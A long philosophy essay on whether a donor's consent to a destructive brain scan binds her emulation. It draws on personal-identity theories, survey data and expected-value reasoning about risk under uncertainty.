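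If consent failed because no self lasts, surgeons would have to justify every operation as they justify treating an unconscious man, by the good it does to the one who wakes. Removing a diseased appendix would pass this test easily. A facelift would be doubtful, since it is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit. Taking a kidney from a man who wants to save his brother would usually fail, because the one who wakes has lost a kidney and gained nothing for his own health. Hardly anybody thinks the surgeon wrongs this man. If the surgeon does not, the fact that no self lasts cannot by itself show that the scanning team wrongs Mara's emulation.

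The conclusion also misreads the no-self view. An imposed risk requires two people, but the view does not replace one lasting person with a series of brief ones. Siderits says it is ultimately false that the person who dies and the person who is reborn are distinct, and also ultimately false that they are the same. At the ultimate level, then, no risk is imposed or self-regarding, and nobody can hold or waive a claim. At the conventional level, the man who wakes with a sore belly is the man who signed, and his consent is valid.

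Anyone who says that all risk is imposed relies on two levels of truth. They use the ultimate level, where no self persists, to deny that the person who consents is the one who bears the risk, and the everyday level, where persons exist, to claim that the risk has a victim. Harris similarly objects that Śāntideva relies on ultimate truth to dismiss self-interest and on everyday opinion to establish that suffering is bad.

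### If nobody is separate

Another reader might conclude that the line between one person and another has no moral weight, because the verses describe sufferings as ownerless and without distinction. On that reading, a scan should be judged by how much suffering and happiness it leads to, and Mara's consent counts for no more than her neighbour's.

This conclusion is much more alarming in a hospital. Suppose a man refuses to donate a kidney. Donating would cause him a month's pain but spare a stranger years of dialysis. If the distinction between the two people has no moral weight, his refusal matters only because it makes the operation more distressing for him. The surgeon could avoid that distress by taking the kidney while he was under anesthesia for another operation. By the same reasoning, a team could scan an unwilling woman without her knowledge if her emulation was likely to be happy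 enough.

A defender of Śāntideva can fairly say that he never recommended anything like this. He asks what is so special about himself, and he urges his reader to give up his own privileges, not to take things from other people. But a rule that lets a man give away his own kidney and forbids a surgeon to take it without his consent relies on the distinction between self and other, which is supposed to have no weight.

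The line might also matter less because we are all parts of something larger. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, observes that Williams seems to assume that a conventional person must be an individual. Harris attributes to Wetlesen a reading on which a person may come to count the selves of others as part of his own, as the hand and foot are parts of one body. Priest and colleagues find this comparison weak because a body's parts make up one functioning whole, whereas people seem to have interests of their own. A hand may pull a thorn from a foot without consent because the foot has no wishes, but the man with the kidney does, and so does an emulation that wants its month of distress to end.

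### One subject for everybody

Some philosophers take the opposite extreme, that every conscious being is the same self. The American philosopher Daniel Kolak calls this open individualism and defends it in *I Am You* (2004). Arnold Zuboff, who taught at University College London, calls his version universalism and sets it out in *Finding Myself* (2025). On this view, you have the experiences of everyone alive. It does not seem so because no brain has access to what happens in the others.

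Zuboff asks us to imagine two unconscious people who exchange the matter of their bodies one piece at a time, until each occupies the other's original body. No single exchange seems to turn either person into the other, and he takes this as evidence that there was never a real boundary between them. A reductionist would say instead that the boundary is vague.

Zuboff also argues from probability. If your existence depended on the meeting of one particular egg and sperm, and on the same luck in every earlier generation, it was extremely unlikely. If universalism is true and you are whoever is conscious, you were bound to exist as long as anyone did. He thinks this is a strong reason to prefer universalism. But a lottery winner should not infer from her luck that she held all the tickets, since somebody wins every lottery.

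If universalism is true, everyone is the same person, so the emulation would be Mara and premise 2 of the consent argument would be true. But every risk that anyone has ever run would then be self-regarding. The head of the scanning team could sign Mara's consent form for her, and a drunk driver who hit a pedestrian would have injured only himself.

A universalist can avoid these results by requiring consent from the particular mind that will have the experience. That rule is sensible for operations, where the same living body signs the consent form and undergoes the suffering. But it treats particular minds as ordinary persons, and we would still have to ask whether Mara on Monday and the emulation on Tuesday are the same mind. Under universalism, Mara has a powerful reason to dread the emulation's distress, but she has the same reason to dread a stranger's, and she has no special authority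 over either.

### Consent as a useful convention

The third conclusion keeps consent by treating it as part of the convention that makes us persons. Siderits thinks we group elements into persons because systems that can examine, control and revise themselves are good at reducing suffering. The same purpose explains why a patient should decide about his own operation. He knows better than his surgeon what he can put up with. His parents taught him to care about his future, so he will consider the risks with some care. If he regrets his choice, he can choose differently next time. A surgeon who needs his consent also has to explain her reasons. None of this requires a lasting self, so a hospital could accept the no-self view and still ask patients for consent as it does now.

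We can then ask whether the convention should include emulations. Siderits developed a rule for deciding which elements to group together in reply to an objection from Williams. If a man's sneeze relieves him and startles the woman beside him, it causes both the relief and the fright, so causation alone does not tell us which feeling belongs to whom. Siderits answers that we should draw the boundaries so that the elements inside have as many causal connections with one another as possible. The man's nose and his relief will go on affecting the same later states. The woman's fright makes her own hand drop a cup, and she soon leaves, so her fright has more connections with her other states than with his.

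By this rule, an accurate emulation made by a destructive scan seems to belong to Mara's series, since nearly everything in its mind on Tuesday comes from her. The rule also allows a series to fork. Siderits suggests that many of us find this inconceivable only because our idea of a person developed in a world without reliable teletransporters.

That would permit us to extend the convention of consent to emulations, but we would still need to know whether it would work as well for them. In some cases it would. Before a destructive scan, Mara expects to wake up in the computer, so she will weigh the odds about as carefully as a surgical patient does. A healthy emulation can use that experience when it decides whether to let anyone copy it. The convention would work less well for a paid donor who expects to go home, or for an emulation with few psychological links to its donor, which could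 learn little from the donor's choice.

Consent to scanning may also lack the useful effect that consent has on surgeons. Hospitals have records of past operations, and patients who survive a bad one can complain, but the first scanning teams would have no such records, and an emulation in severe distress might be unable to complain. If the donor's signature excused the team from all responsibility for scan errors, it would protect them when scanners were at their worst. A better convention would let the signature authorise an accurate emulation without releasing the team from its duty of care to a damaged one.

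Bamford and Danaher's social view of identity seemed to let Mara's relatives create consent by agreeing to call the emulation Mara. Siderits's account avoids this fault because it justifies a convention only if the convention reduces suffering, and the emulation's suffering counts as much as anyone's. In practice, though, donors and companies would draw up the rules before any emulations existed to object, and both would gain from permissive ones.

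Many liberals will also dislike basing the right to decide on its results. If a committee made better decisions about scans than donors do, this account would seem to favour letting the committee decide. Feinberg thought people had a right to decide foolishly, and such a right does not depend on producing good results. A defender can reply that committees with such powers tend to abuse them, but this makes the right depend on how committees behave.

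The distressed emulation might ask whether it really agreed to this. On the conventional account, the team could say at most that the emulation agreed according to a practice that prevents more suffering than the alternatives. That answer offers little comfort, but a patient in agony after an operation could be given no deeper one.

### Whether denying the self changes what people fear

Siderits thinks we learn to care about our own futures in particular. If so, people who come to reject the self might weaken this habit, and a convention that included emulations might be easy to adopt. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested part of this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

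Researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The same people rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7. A group of 1,585 completed a questionnaire about dying in a year's time, which included four items on the destruction of the self, also scored from 1 to 7.

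Finally, 1,181 people imagined having a fatal illness and one dose of a drug that would give them six more months. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, whom it would help for anything from a month to more than five years, depending on the case. The last column of the table gives the share who kept the drug in every case. The researchers did not offer this choice to lay Buddhists.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Always kept the drug |
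|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

The monastics denied the self most firmly, and 95 per cent of them said that its absence was a reason not to fear death. Yet they were the most afraid of the self's destruction and the least generous, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from their beliefs. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer, put the fear score at only 2.23.

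Nichols and colleagues suspect that the no-self doctrine had not changed the monastics' deeper sense of themselves. Remembering an experience makes it seem to be one's own, whatever one believes about selves. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan yogi Milarepa, who recalls his grief at finding his mother's bones as something that had happened to him. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that argument can remove from an innate one that only long meditation can remove.

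None of the participants was a long-term meditator, so the study does not show that Buddhist practice fails to reduce the fear of death. It covered a single Buddhist tradition, and the groups differed in many ways besides their beliefs about the self, so it cannot show that denying the self makes people more afraid. On the questionnaire as a whole, the monastics were no more afraid than most other groups. The choice about the drug was hypothetical, and some monastics may have thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's. The results have no bearing on whether there is a self.

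They do suggest that argument alone does little to change whom people regard as themselves. The convention of consent could probably survive among people who reject the self, because they still care about their own futures. Extending the convention to emulations might be hard for the same reason, since a donor could accept Siderits's reasoning and still feel, just before the scan, that she was about to die. If she told the team that the scan could not harm her because she had no self to lose, they would be wise to ask again whether she was afraid.

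## Whether a remembered consent binds the emulation

It is harder for an emulation than for a child to say that it never asked to exist, because the emulation remembers reading the consent form, weighing the odds and signing. It also remembers the reasons that seemed good at the time.

Remembering a consent is not enough to make it the emulation's own. In Parfit's example, Jane has some of Paul's memories copied into her brain. She might seem to remember agreeing to an operation when it was Paul who agreed, but that would not entitle a surgeon to operate on her. For the signature to bind the emulation, the emulation must be linked to the signer in some further way. Numerical identity would be enough, and perhaps strong psychological links would be too. Other philosophers start from activities such as carrying out plans or answering for one's actions, and ask what ties a person to her past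 for those purposes.

### Korsgaard on acting as one person

In her 1989 reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes anyone the same person next year. But she thinks we still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as lasting agents. A woman may want several incompatible things at once, but she has only one body to act with, so she has to choose one. After surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of his brain, one man tried to hug his wife with one hand and push her away with the other.

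The same need extends over time. A career or a marriage takes years, and nobody can pursue one without counting on her future self to carry on. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Korsgaard's argument relies on the body only because people currently act with bodies. She accepts that the philosopher Thomas Nagel's imaginary "series-persons", whom their society replaces with a new replica every year after the age of thirty, would be persons, because they could carry out plans and keep up friendships across the replacements. After a destructive scan, Mara's emulation is much like the next replica in such a series, since it takes up her plans and nobody else is pursuing them. On Korsgaard's account, it seems natural to treat Monday's signature as the emulation's own earlier decision.

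Korsgaard denies that copies existing at the same time would together make up one person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life. A woman at home and her emulation in a computer would lead separate lives, and neither could make the other's decisions.

Korsgaard also cares about how a person comes to change. Philosophers who write about identity often imagine a mad surgeon who rewrites a victim's character. Korsgaard thinks part of the reason we feel the victim is gone is that the change came from outside. Someone who chooses to overcome her cowardice remains herself, even if she does it with a pill. So a healthy emulation could make decisions over forty years that leave it very unlike Mara, and the signature would still be its own. A scan error that changed her values overnight is closer to the surgeon's work, although she knew she was risking it. As with psychological links,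 consent binds the altered emulations least, but here the reason is who made the change rather than how large it was.

This account suits people who plan their lives as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) cites Galen Strawson, who describes himself and others as having little sense that the self they are now was there in the past or will be there in the future. Such people still act. Perhaps agency unifies only stretches of a life, in which case Korsgaard's view and Parfit's would often agree about where one stretch ends.

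Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which exists once citizens have adopted a way of settling disputes and making decisions. A state's old laws stay in force until it repeals them. The comparison suggests that an emulation that inherited Mara's decision would also inherit her power to reverse it.

### David Shoemaker on owning a past act

David Shoemaker (not Sydney Shoemaker, who proposed quasi-memory) doubts that one relation can answer every practical question. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), he suggested that concerns such as responsibility and compensation may each be related to identity in a different way. He develops the idea in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), where he argues that what matters is whether an action, experience or burden is a person's own, and that owning an action is a different relation from being identical to whoever performed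 it.

A person can be responsible for an act, or "own" it, without being identical to whoever performed it. If five people rob a bank together, each owns the robbery. A father who orders his children to smash a neighbour's valuables owns the smashing. If a man does something and then divides in two, both successors may own what he did. Shoemaker suggests that a person owns a past act when the values and concerns that produced it survive in him. On this view, he could lose most of his memories to a blow on the head and still own it.

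Compensation works differently. Suppose you break Johann's wrist, and he then enters a fugue state that changes his character so much that Shoemaker renames him Sebastian. You can still compensate for the injury by healing Sebastian's wrist, because it is the wrist you broke.

Shoemaker does not discuss consent, so we have to ask which kind of ownership consent requires. If consent works like responsibility, Mara's signature belongs to any emulation that keeps the values that led her to sign. That would include two emulations made from the same scan, and an impaired one that has lost most of her memories but kept her appetite for life. It would exclude an emulation that cannot understand why anyone would want to be scanned.

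But an act can be someone's own without achieving its purpose. Suppose Mara sells her neighbour's car and then divides. The sale is both successors' own act, and we may blame both of them for it, but the car was never hers to sell. Likewise, if the emulation is a new person, the signature may be its own act even though the signer did not hold the claims it was meant to waive. Shoemaker's account lets a team truthfully say "You signed this" to more emulations. It may also weaken their complaint, since an emulation shares responsibility for a gamble if the decision to take it was its own, but it does not show that they waived anything.

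### Schechtman and the emulation's own story

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Marya Schechtman, who criticized quasi-memory, separates the question of what makes a person at one time the same as a person at another from the question of what makes an action or experience truly somebody's. In her early work she answered the second question with a narrative view, on which an action is a person's own if it fits correctly into the story that person tells of their life.

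An emulation could easily tell such a story, in which it signed on Monday, woke on Tuesday, and has been trying to get used to its new surroundings ever since. But the story must also be correct, and if the emulation is a new person, it is telling Mara's past as its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a narrative of this kind presupposes that the teller was there, so it cannot establish that she was.

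The emulation's own account of who signed the form cannot settle whether the consent binds it. A contented emulation might say, "I signed the form," while one in distress might say, "A woman called Mara signed it, not me." The team needed to know before creating the emulation whether it had permission, so that permission cannot have depended on how the emulation would feel about the result.

Schechtman later stopped requiring people to be storytellers. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin, she now compares identity to a piece of music, a structure that unfolds over time. A person's life includes her infancy and perhaps her dementia, and other people help hold it together by naming, dressing and visiting her. The emulation has parts of such a life, including a husband who talks to it every evening, but it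 lacks a human body. If his visits helped make it Mara, they would also help make her consent cover its pain, which is the trouble with Bamford and Danaher's social view.

### The argument from withdrawal

A team can settle much of what it needs to know without choosing among these accounts. The following argument is an inference from the ordinary rules of consent, and none of the philosophers cited above defends it:

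1. Someone who has consented to a continuing risk may normally withdraw that consent.
2. If the emulation is the donor, it gave the consent, so it may withdraw it.
3. If the emulation is somebody else, it never consented, so the donor's consent cannot override its refusal.
4. So once the emulation can refuse, its own decision governs what happens next, whoever it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice about a dementia patient who once refused life-saving treatment and now says that she wants to live. If she is the same person, her present wish would normally override her past one, just as a man who swore at 20 never to pass up a steak may refuse one now that he is a vegetarian. If she is a different person, it is hard to see why the earlier person's wishes should count against hers. Her case remains difficult because she is no longer competent, but a healthy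 emulation would be, so the argument applies to it more clearly.

The argument holds in borderline cases. An emulation with half of Mara's memories might be partly the signer and partly a stranger, but its refusal should stand either way, because a signer may withdraw consent and a stranger never gave it. Lewis would say that a donor who later branches was two people who signed together, and in that case each can withdraw for itself.

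The donor's consent counts only until the emulation can first refuse, and the team largely controls how long that takes. Suppose the emulation runs at ten times normal speed and a technician checks on it once a day. It could experience up to ten days of distress before anyone heard its refusal. If it could pause itself from the moment it woke, the distress might last only seconds.

Withdrawing consent does not change what has already been done. A patient cannot withdraw consent to an operation he has already had, and an emulation cannot undo the scan. Whether the team wronged the emulation by waking it, and by exposing it to whatever it felt before it could object, still depends on whether it is Mara. Its debts depend on this too. If Mara promised to pay for the scan out of later earnings, the emulation owes the money if it is Mara, and probably does not if it is someone else. In either case,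 her earlier agreement to an experiment does not oblige the emulation to take part in it.

The argument is weakest on what a refusal can achieve. Someone who leaves a drug trial can return to their earlier life, but an emulation made by a destructive scan has none to return to. If its only alternative to its present conditions is deletion, the right to withdraw gives it little real choice. A team that relied on this right would have to offer other options, such as different surroundings, a slower running speed or a transfer to another host.

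### Emulations that cannot refuse

The argument gives the wrong answer if it is applied mechanically to an emulation that can never communicate. Such an emulation would never get a chance to refuse, so Mara's consent would bind it for as long as it ran. But her consent probably applies least to this kind of emulation, because the faults that left it unable to communicate may well have damaged its links to her too.

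It would be safer to treat the donor's consent as covering a short period that only the emulation can extend. Scuba divers follow a similar rule. If a diver signals to ask whether her partner is all right and he does not answer, she assumes he is in trouble. A team could question the emulation at intervals measured in its own time and pause it if it gave no clear answer. A mistaken pause would do little harm to a healthy emulation, whereas mistaking silence for contentment could leave a distressed one suffering for its whole month. After a pause, a guardian would have to decide what was good for the emulation, using Mara's signature as evidence of what she valued.

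An emulation's first refusal would not always be competent. Patients coming round from an anaesthetic sometimes shout and pull at their drips, and nurses do not treat this as a considered decision to refuse treatment. An emulation might similarly panic in its first minutes because it could not feel a heartbeat.

### Ulysses contracts

A donor who expected to panic might try to bind the emulation in advance. Ethicists call such an agreement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore his pleas. Some people with bipolar disorder sign similar instructions asking doctors to treat them during an episode even if they refuse at the time. If Mara could validly give up the power to withdraw, step 2 of the argument would fail.

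Ulysses had good reason to have himself tied to the mast. The Sirens' song would cloud his judgment, the ship would soon be past the island, and he could expect to be grateful afterwards. If the emulation is Mara, her instruction to ignore any request for deletion during its first day has much the same justification. An instruction to ignore such requests for ten years looks more like the slavery contract that Mill would not enforce. If the emulation is somebody else, Mara has tried to bind another person, and even the one-day instruction has no force as a contract.

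Parfit describes a harder case, in which nobody's judgment is clouded. A young Russian socialist knows that he will inherit large estates and fears that wealth will change his values. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he tells her to refuse even if he later asks for it. An emulation that calmly decides it does not want a life in software is like the older Russian, who has simply changed his mind.

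Korsgaard distinguishes changes that a person makes from changes that happen to her. If the emulation changed its mind by thinking about its new life, the decision is its own, and the emulation has as much authority as Mara had on Monday. If a scan error replaced its values, Korsgaard's account suggests that it is no longer the agent who signed, so the contract does not bind it.

A team would seldom need such a contract. When a frightened emulation asks for deletion, the team can pause it, change whatever is frightening it and ask again later. Doctors may similarly delay acting on a delirious patient's irreversible request, whether or not he has signed anything. But the team should pause the emulation immediately, whatever the donor wrote.

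### Approval after waking

Most healthy emulations will probably say they are glad to exist, and their makers will be tempted to take this as proof that they did nothing wrong. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* expected an enthusiast's emulation to be enthusiastic by definition, but expected a faithful emulation of someone with philosophical reservations to be uncomfortable and unhappy to learn what it was, unless the donor had already made peace with the idea. Two equally good scans could therefore produce one grateful emulation and one resentful one, only because the donors held different opinions.

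Approval from an enthusiast's emulation proves little about whether the team behaved properly. Suppose, using invented figures, that such an emulation approves of its creation 99 times in 100 if the team behaved properly and 95 times in 100 if the team took an unjustified risk. Approval is then almost as likely in one case as in the other, but disapproval is five times as likely if the team was at fault. It would take about 39 approvals, from emulations of different donors, to balance one disapproval. Approval from a sceptic's emulation would be better evidence, because nobody could have predicted it from the donor's opinions.

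The emulations that survive to be asked whether they approve may also be a biased sample. A company that deleted each unhappy emulation within its first week could truthfully report that all its emulations approved. The remaining emulations would depend on the company for their existence, which would give them a reason to hide any disapproval.

Sincere approval may still matter to the person who gives it. An emulation can forgive its makers or decide not to demand compensation. But forgiving a reckless driver does not make his driving any less reckless, and the 90 healthy emulations cannot forgive the makers on behalf of the two in distress.

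### Consent from compliant minds

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) offer tentative principles for a world that humans share with conscious software. They hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it do work without that consent. But they deny that such consent reliably protects digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. Their doubts do not depend on the emulation being a different person from the one emulated, since they think an emulation can count as survival for that person, much like waking from a coma.

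Consent may be an inadequate safeguard for two reasons. Someone may engineer it by building a mind that wants to agree. Or an unusually compliant individual may copy itself to meet employers' demand for such workers, until its copies form a huge exploited underclass.

The second danger is that a company could select for compliance, without tampering with anyone's mind. Suppose it interviews 10,000 volunteers, scans the one who finds it hardest to say no, and runs 1,000 emulations of him. Each can withdraw at any time, but almost none ever will. Each also meets the usual conditions for valid consent as well as the donor did. The argument from withdrawal gives them a right that the company selected them not to use, so they would need protections that do not depend on their asking, such as limits on working hours and on the number of copies.

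Editing an emulation to make it content with its work would be worse. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to design a new mind with particular motives. But an emulation begins with the donor's motives, and on Korsgaard's account a change its makers imposed on those motives would not be the emulation's own. Any later agreement to the work would reflect what its makers wanted.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that makers should design and treat digital minds so that the minds are likely to approve of having been created. They warn against creating any mind that would probably be miserable, even if it would approve, mainly because someone could have engineered it to consent to misery. A liberal could object that some people live with severe pain and are glad to be alive, and that nobody else should overrule them. This is a strong objection to switching off an emulation that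 wants to continue, but a weaker one to a rule about creation, because if the emulation would be a new person, there is nobody yet to overrule.

The rule is hardest to accept if the emulation would be the donor. A dying woman might prefer a miserable life in software to no life at all, and refusing to run her emulation would then mean letting her die against her wishes. Running Mara's scan would not break the rule, since a 2 in 100 chance of a month's distress does not make misery likely. But if the team checked the finished scan and found a fault that would probably leave the emulation in lasting pain, the rule would forbid running it, even though Mara had signed and her emulation would almost certainly stand by her signature.

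## Deciding when it is uncertain whether the emulation is the donor

Once an emulation can refuse, the argument from withdrawal lets a team respect its decision without knowing whether it is the donor. But the team must decide whether to scan the donor, Mara, before the emulation exists. Whether her consent covers the risk depends on whether the emulation will be her, and the team can only estimate how likely that is.

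### How far opinion divides

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54 per cent of the 1,016 people who answered this question accepted or leaned towards death, 27 per cent towards survival, and 19 per cent gave some other answer.

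Philosophers were more evenly divided over teletransportation. Of 1,575 respondents, 40 per cent answered that the person dies and 35 per cent that the person survives. On personal identity in general, 44 per cent of 1,615 respondents favoured a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view.

The psychological view is the most popular theory of identity, but survival is not the most popular answer on uploading. One explanation is that the uploading question did not say that the emulation would be conscious. A philosopher who thinks that software cannot have experiences would answer "death" whatever her theory of identity. So the 54 per cent who answered "death" are not all rejecting premise 2, which concerns a conscious emulation.

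The survey in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* produced nearly the opposite result. Of the 46 preservation specialists invited in 2025, 22 replied. The researchers asked them what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", supposing it was as good as it could be. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards thinking that it would be revival and that their experience would continue. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned the other way, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and these people chose a field that depends on revival being possible. The paper also cites a survey of cryonicists, people who hope to be revived after freezing, in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

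Studies of the general public have mostly asked about copied bodies. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Weaver and Turri in which a machine copies a man, Derek, and beams him to two planets. One copy hugs his mother on Mars while the other hugs his wife on Venus. Seventy per cent of participants answered that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. Under every other option, at least one of the huggers was someone else. Taken literally, the popular answer conflicts with the proof that one donor cannot be two emulations.

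De Freitas and Rips doubted that people meant it literally. They asked 350 online participants to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, then asked, "who do you believe is you?" When the original survived and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87 per cent chose the original and 13 per cent chose both. Across all versions, 6 per cent chose the copy when the story described it from the outside, and 33 per cent when it described what it was like to wake up as the copy. This supports Williams's suspicion that our judgments depend on how we imagine a case.

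In a further experiment both Dereks come home in the evening. Sixty-two per cent of one group said that both were Derek. Asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57 per cent of another group said both. De Freitas and Rips think the lower figure shows people retreating from their answer once they see its practical consequences, but the difference is only five points. *Putting your money where your self is* asked people to imagine splitting into two successors who inherited different features. Whether participants treated both as the original varied from person to person and with the strength of each successor's claim.

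Research on public attitudes to uploading has also measured approval, which is different from belief about identity because someone may approve of a procedure she thinks is fatal, or condemn one she thinks she would survive. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in no afterlife approved of uploading more than people who were certain of one.

### Why a majority does not settle the matter

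In Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Bourget and Chalmers suggest two modest uses for their survey. It may help future historians, and it can support claims about which views philosophers should take seriously. By that standard, the survey shows that a team should take seriously both the possibility that Mara survives and the possibility that she does not. Philosophers often learn about identity from the same few thought experiments, so a large majority could share a mistake.

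The share of people who hold a view also differs from the probability that it is true. Suppose one philosopher in three expects survival and two in three expect death, which is roughly the division among those who chose one of the two answers. If each is only 60 per cent sure, their average confidence in survival is about 47 per cent, so a two-to-one majority for death would be compatible with nearly even odds.

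A team would do better to use surveys to check its own reasoning than to copy its estimate from one. Copying would give it about 0.3 from the philosophers and more than 0.7 from the practitioners. If the team is almost certain that Mara will survive, it should ask what it knows that most philosophers have missed.

### Weighing the harm by credence

One way to act under uncertainty is to weigh each possibility by one's credence in it, meaning one's degree of belief from 0 to 1. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a general version of this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should choose the act with the highest expected value across the theories, if the theories can be compared. Acting only on the most likely theory would ignore how terrible the act might be if another theory were true. Mara's team can use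 the same method, although it is unsure about a fact of identity as well as about morality.

Let *p* be the team's credence that the emulation is the donor, and let *w* be the weight left to a harm that its bearer consented to. A harm that nobody consented to has a weight of 1. It would be too strong to set *w* at 0, since a surgeon should still spare her patient any pain she can, even if he has agreed to it. With probability *p* the harm counts for *w*, and with probability 1 − *p* it counts in full. Its expected weight is therefore

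*pw* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *w*).

Suppose *w* is 0.1. If the team's credence is 0.3, the harm counts at 0.73 of its full weight, so Mara's consent makes little difference. If the credence is 0.9, the harm counts at only 0.19.

This assumes that, if the emulation is Mara, her consent covers it completely. For the two emulations in severe distress, we supposed earlier that only 0.2 of the donor's consent carried over, because scan errors weakened the psychological links. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.2 gives 0.18, so the distress has an expected weight of about 0.84. The table gives the expected weight of a harm for other values.

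| Credence that the emulation is the donor | Consent carried over | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

How much weight consent removes hardly matters for the distressed emulations. If *w* were 0.1, even a team certain that each emulation was its donor would have to give their distress a weight of 0.82. Raising the credence in identity from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the weight only from 0.95 to 0.84, whereas noticing the distress in half the time would halve the harm.

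The correction can also change a decision. In the earlier calculation of expected benefit, the two months of distress cancelled out 2,000 good months. At a weight of 0.19 they would cancel out only 380, which the 90 healthy emulations would live through in about four months. At 0.84 they would cancel out 1,680, which would take almost 19 months. A team with a credence of 0.9 that forgot about the damaged links would think its scans were worthwhile more than 14 months too soon.

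The formula assumes that Mara's consent was valid and mentioned this kind of harm, and that consent reduces a harm's weight by a fixed proportion. It also assumes that *p* is the credence that an accurate emulation would be Mara. If the team had already lowered *p* because this emulation was damaged, multiplying by 0.2 would count the damage twice.

Someone who holds that consent is all or nothing would reject the calculation, because Mara either waived the emulation's claim or did not, so the true weight of the harm is never 0.84. This alone is a weak objection, since an expected value need not be a possible result. For example, the average roll of a die is 3.5. The better objection is that respecting a claim is different from reducing a quantity of harm. If a surgeon is 90 per cent sure that the man on the table is the one who signed the form, she should check his wristband rather than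 operate with a tenth of her usual reluctance.

On the all-or-nothing view, if 0.2 falls below the minimum that consent requires, the distress counts in full whatever the team's credence. If 0.2 is enough, consent carries over completely and the weight is 0.19. The figure of 0.84 makes sense only if consent comes in degrees.

### Refusing a serious chance of wronging someone

The example of the surgeon with the wristband suggests a different rule, to refuse any act with a serious chance of wronging someone. An IEET post on uploading mentions a controversial argument about abortion with this structure. Some people conclude that one should avoid abortion even if unsure whether it is wrong, because it might be a grave wrong and avoiding it carries no comparable moral risk.

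The rule needs a threshold, since almost any act might wrong somebody. In Mara's case, the chance of severe distress is 2 per cent. With a credence of 0.3 that the emulation is the donor, the chance of putting someone who never consented into severe distress is 0.7 × 2 per cent, or 1.4 per cent. With a credence of 0.9, it is 0.2 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent would therefore forbid the scan at a credence of 0.3 and allow it at 0.9.

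These small figures could mislead a company that planned many scans. Suppose that it makes 10,000 emulations and 200 wake in severe distress. If the psychological view is true, probably all 200 are their donors, and if the biological view is true, none of them are. A credence of 0.9 therefore does not mean that about 20 of the 200 will be new people. It means roughly a one in ten chance that all of them are. Scan errors average out over many scans, but a mistake about identity repeats itself each time. (The further-fact view is an exception, because the answer might vary from donor to donor.)

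Weighing by credence treats a one in ten chance of wronging 200 people as equivalent to wronging 20 for certain. A cautious team may think the first is worse and apply its threshold to the whole programme, which would then fail. This seems reasonable for scans of healthy donors, who lose little if the company waits. It is harder to defend to a dying donor, because if the emulation would have been her, she dies as a result of the refusal.

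### Agar's wager

The donor faces the same uncertainty about her own interests. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that it would be irrational for almost anyone to upload destructively, even someone fairly confident of surviving. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could amount to thinking. Agar contrasts Searle's view with that of Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to become vastly more intelligent as software.

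Agar compares the outcomes of uploading and refusing to upload. If you refuse, you live whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, and you can still have any enhancements that leave your brain intact. If you upload and Kurzweil is right, you live longer and become far more intelligent. If you upload and Searle is right, you die and an unconscious machine replaces you. Agar thinks that a credence of 20 per cent in Searle's view, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

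A simple expected-value calculation can favour uploading even if the donor might not survive it. A woman with 50 years left to live and an 80 per cent chance of surviving the upload would break even if her life as software were worth 62.5 biological years, and an uploaded life might last for centuries.

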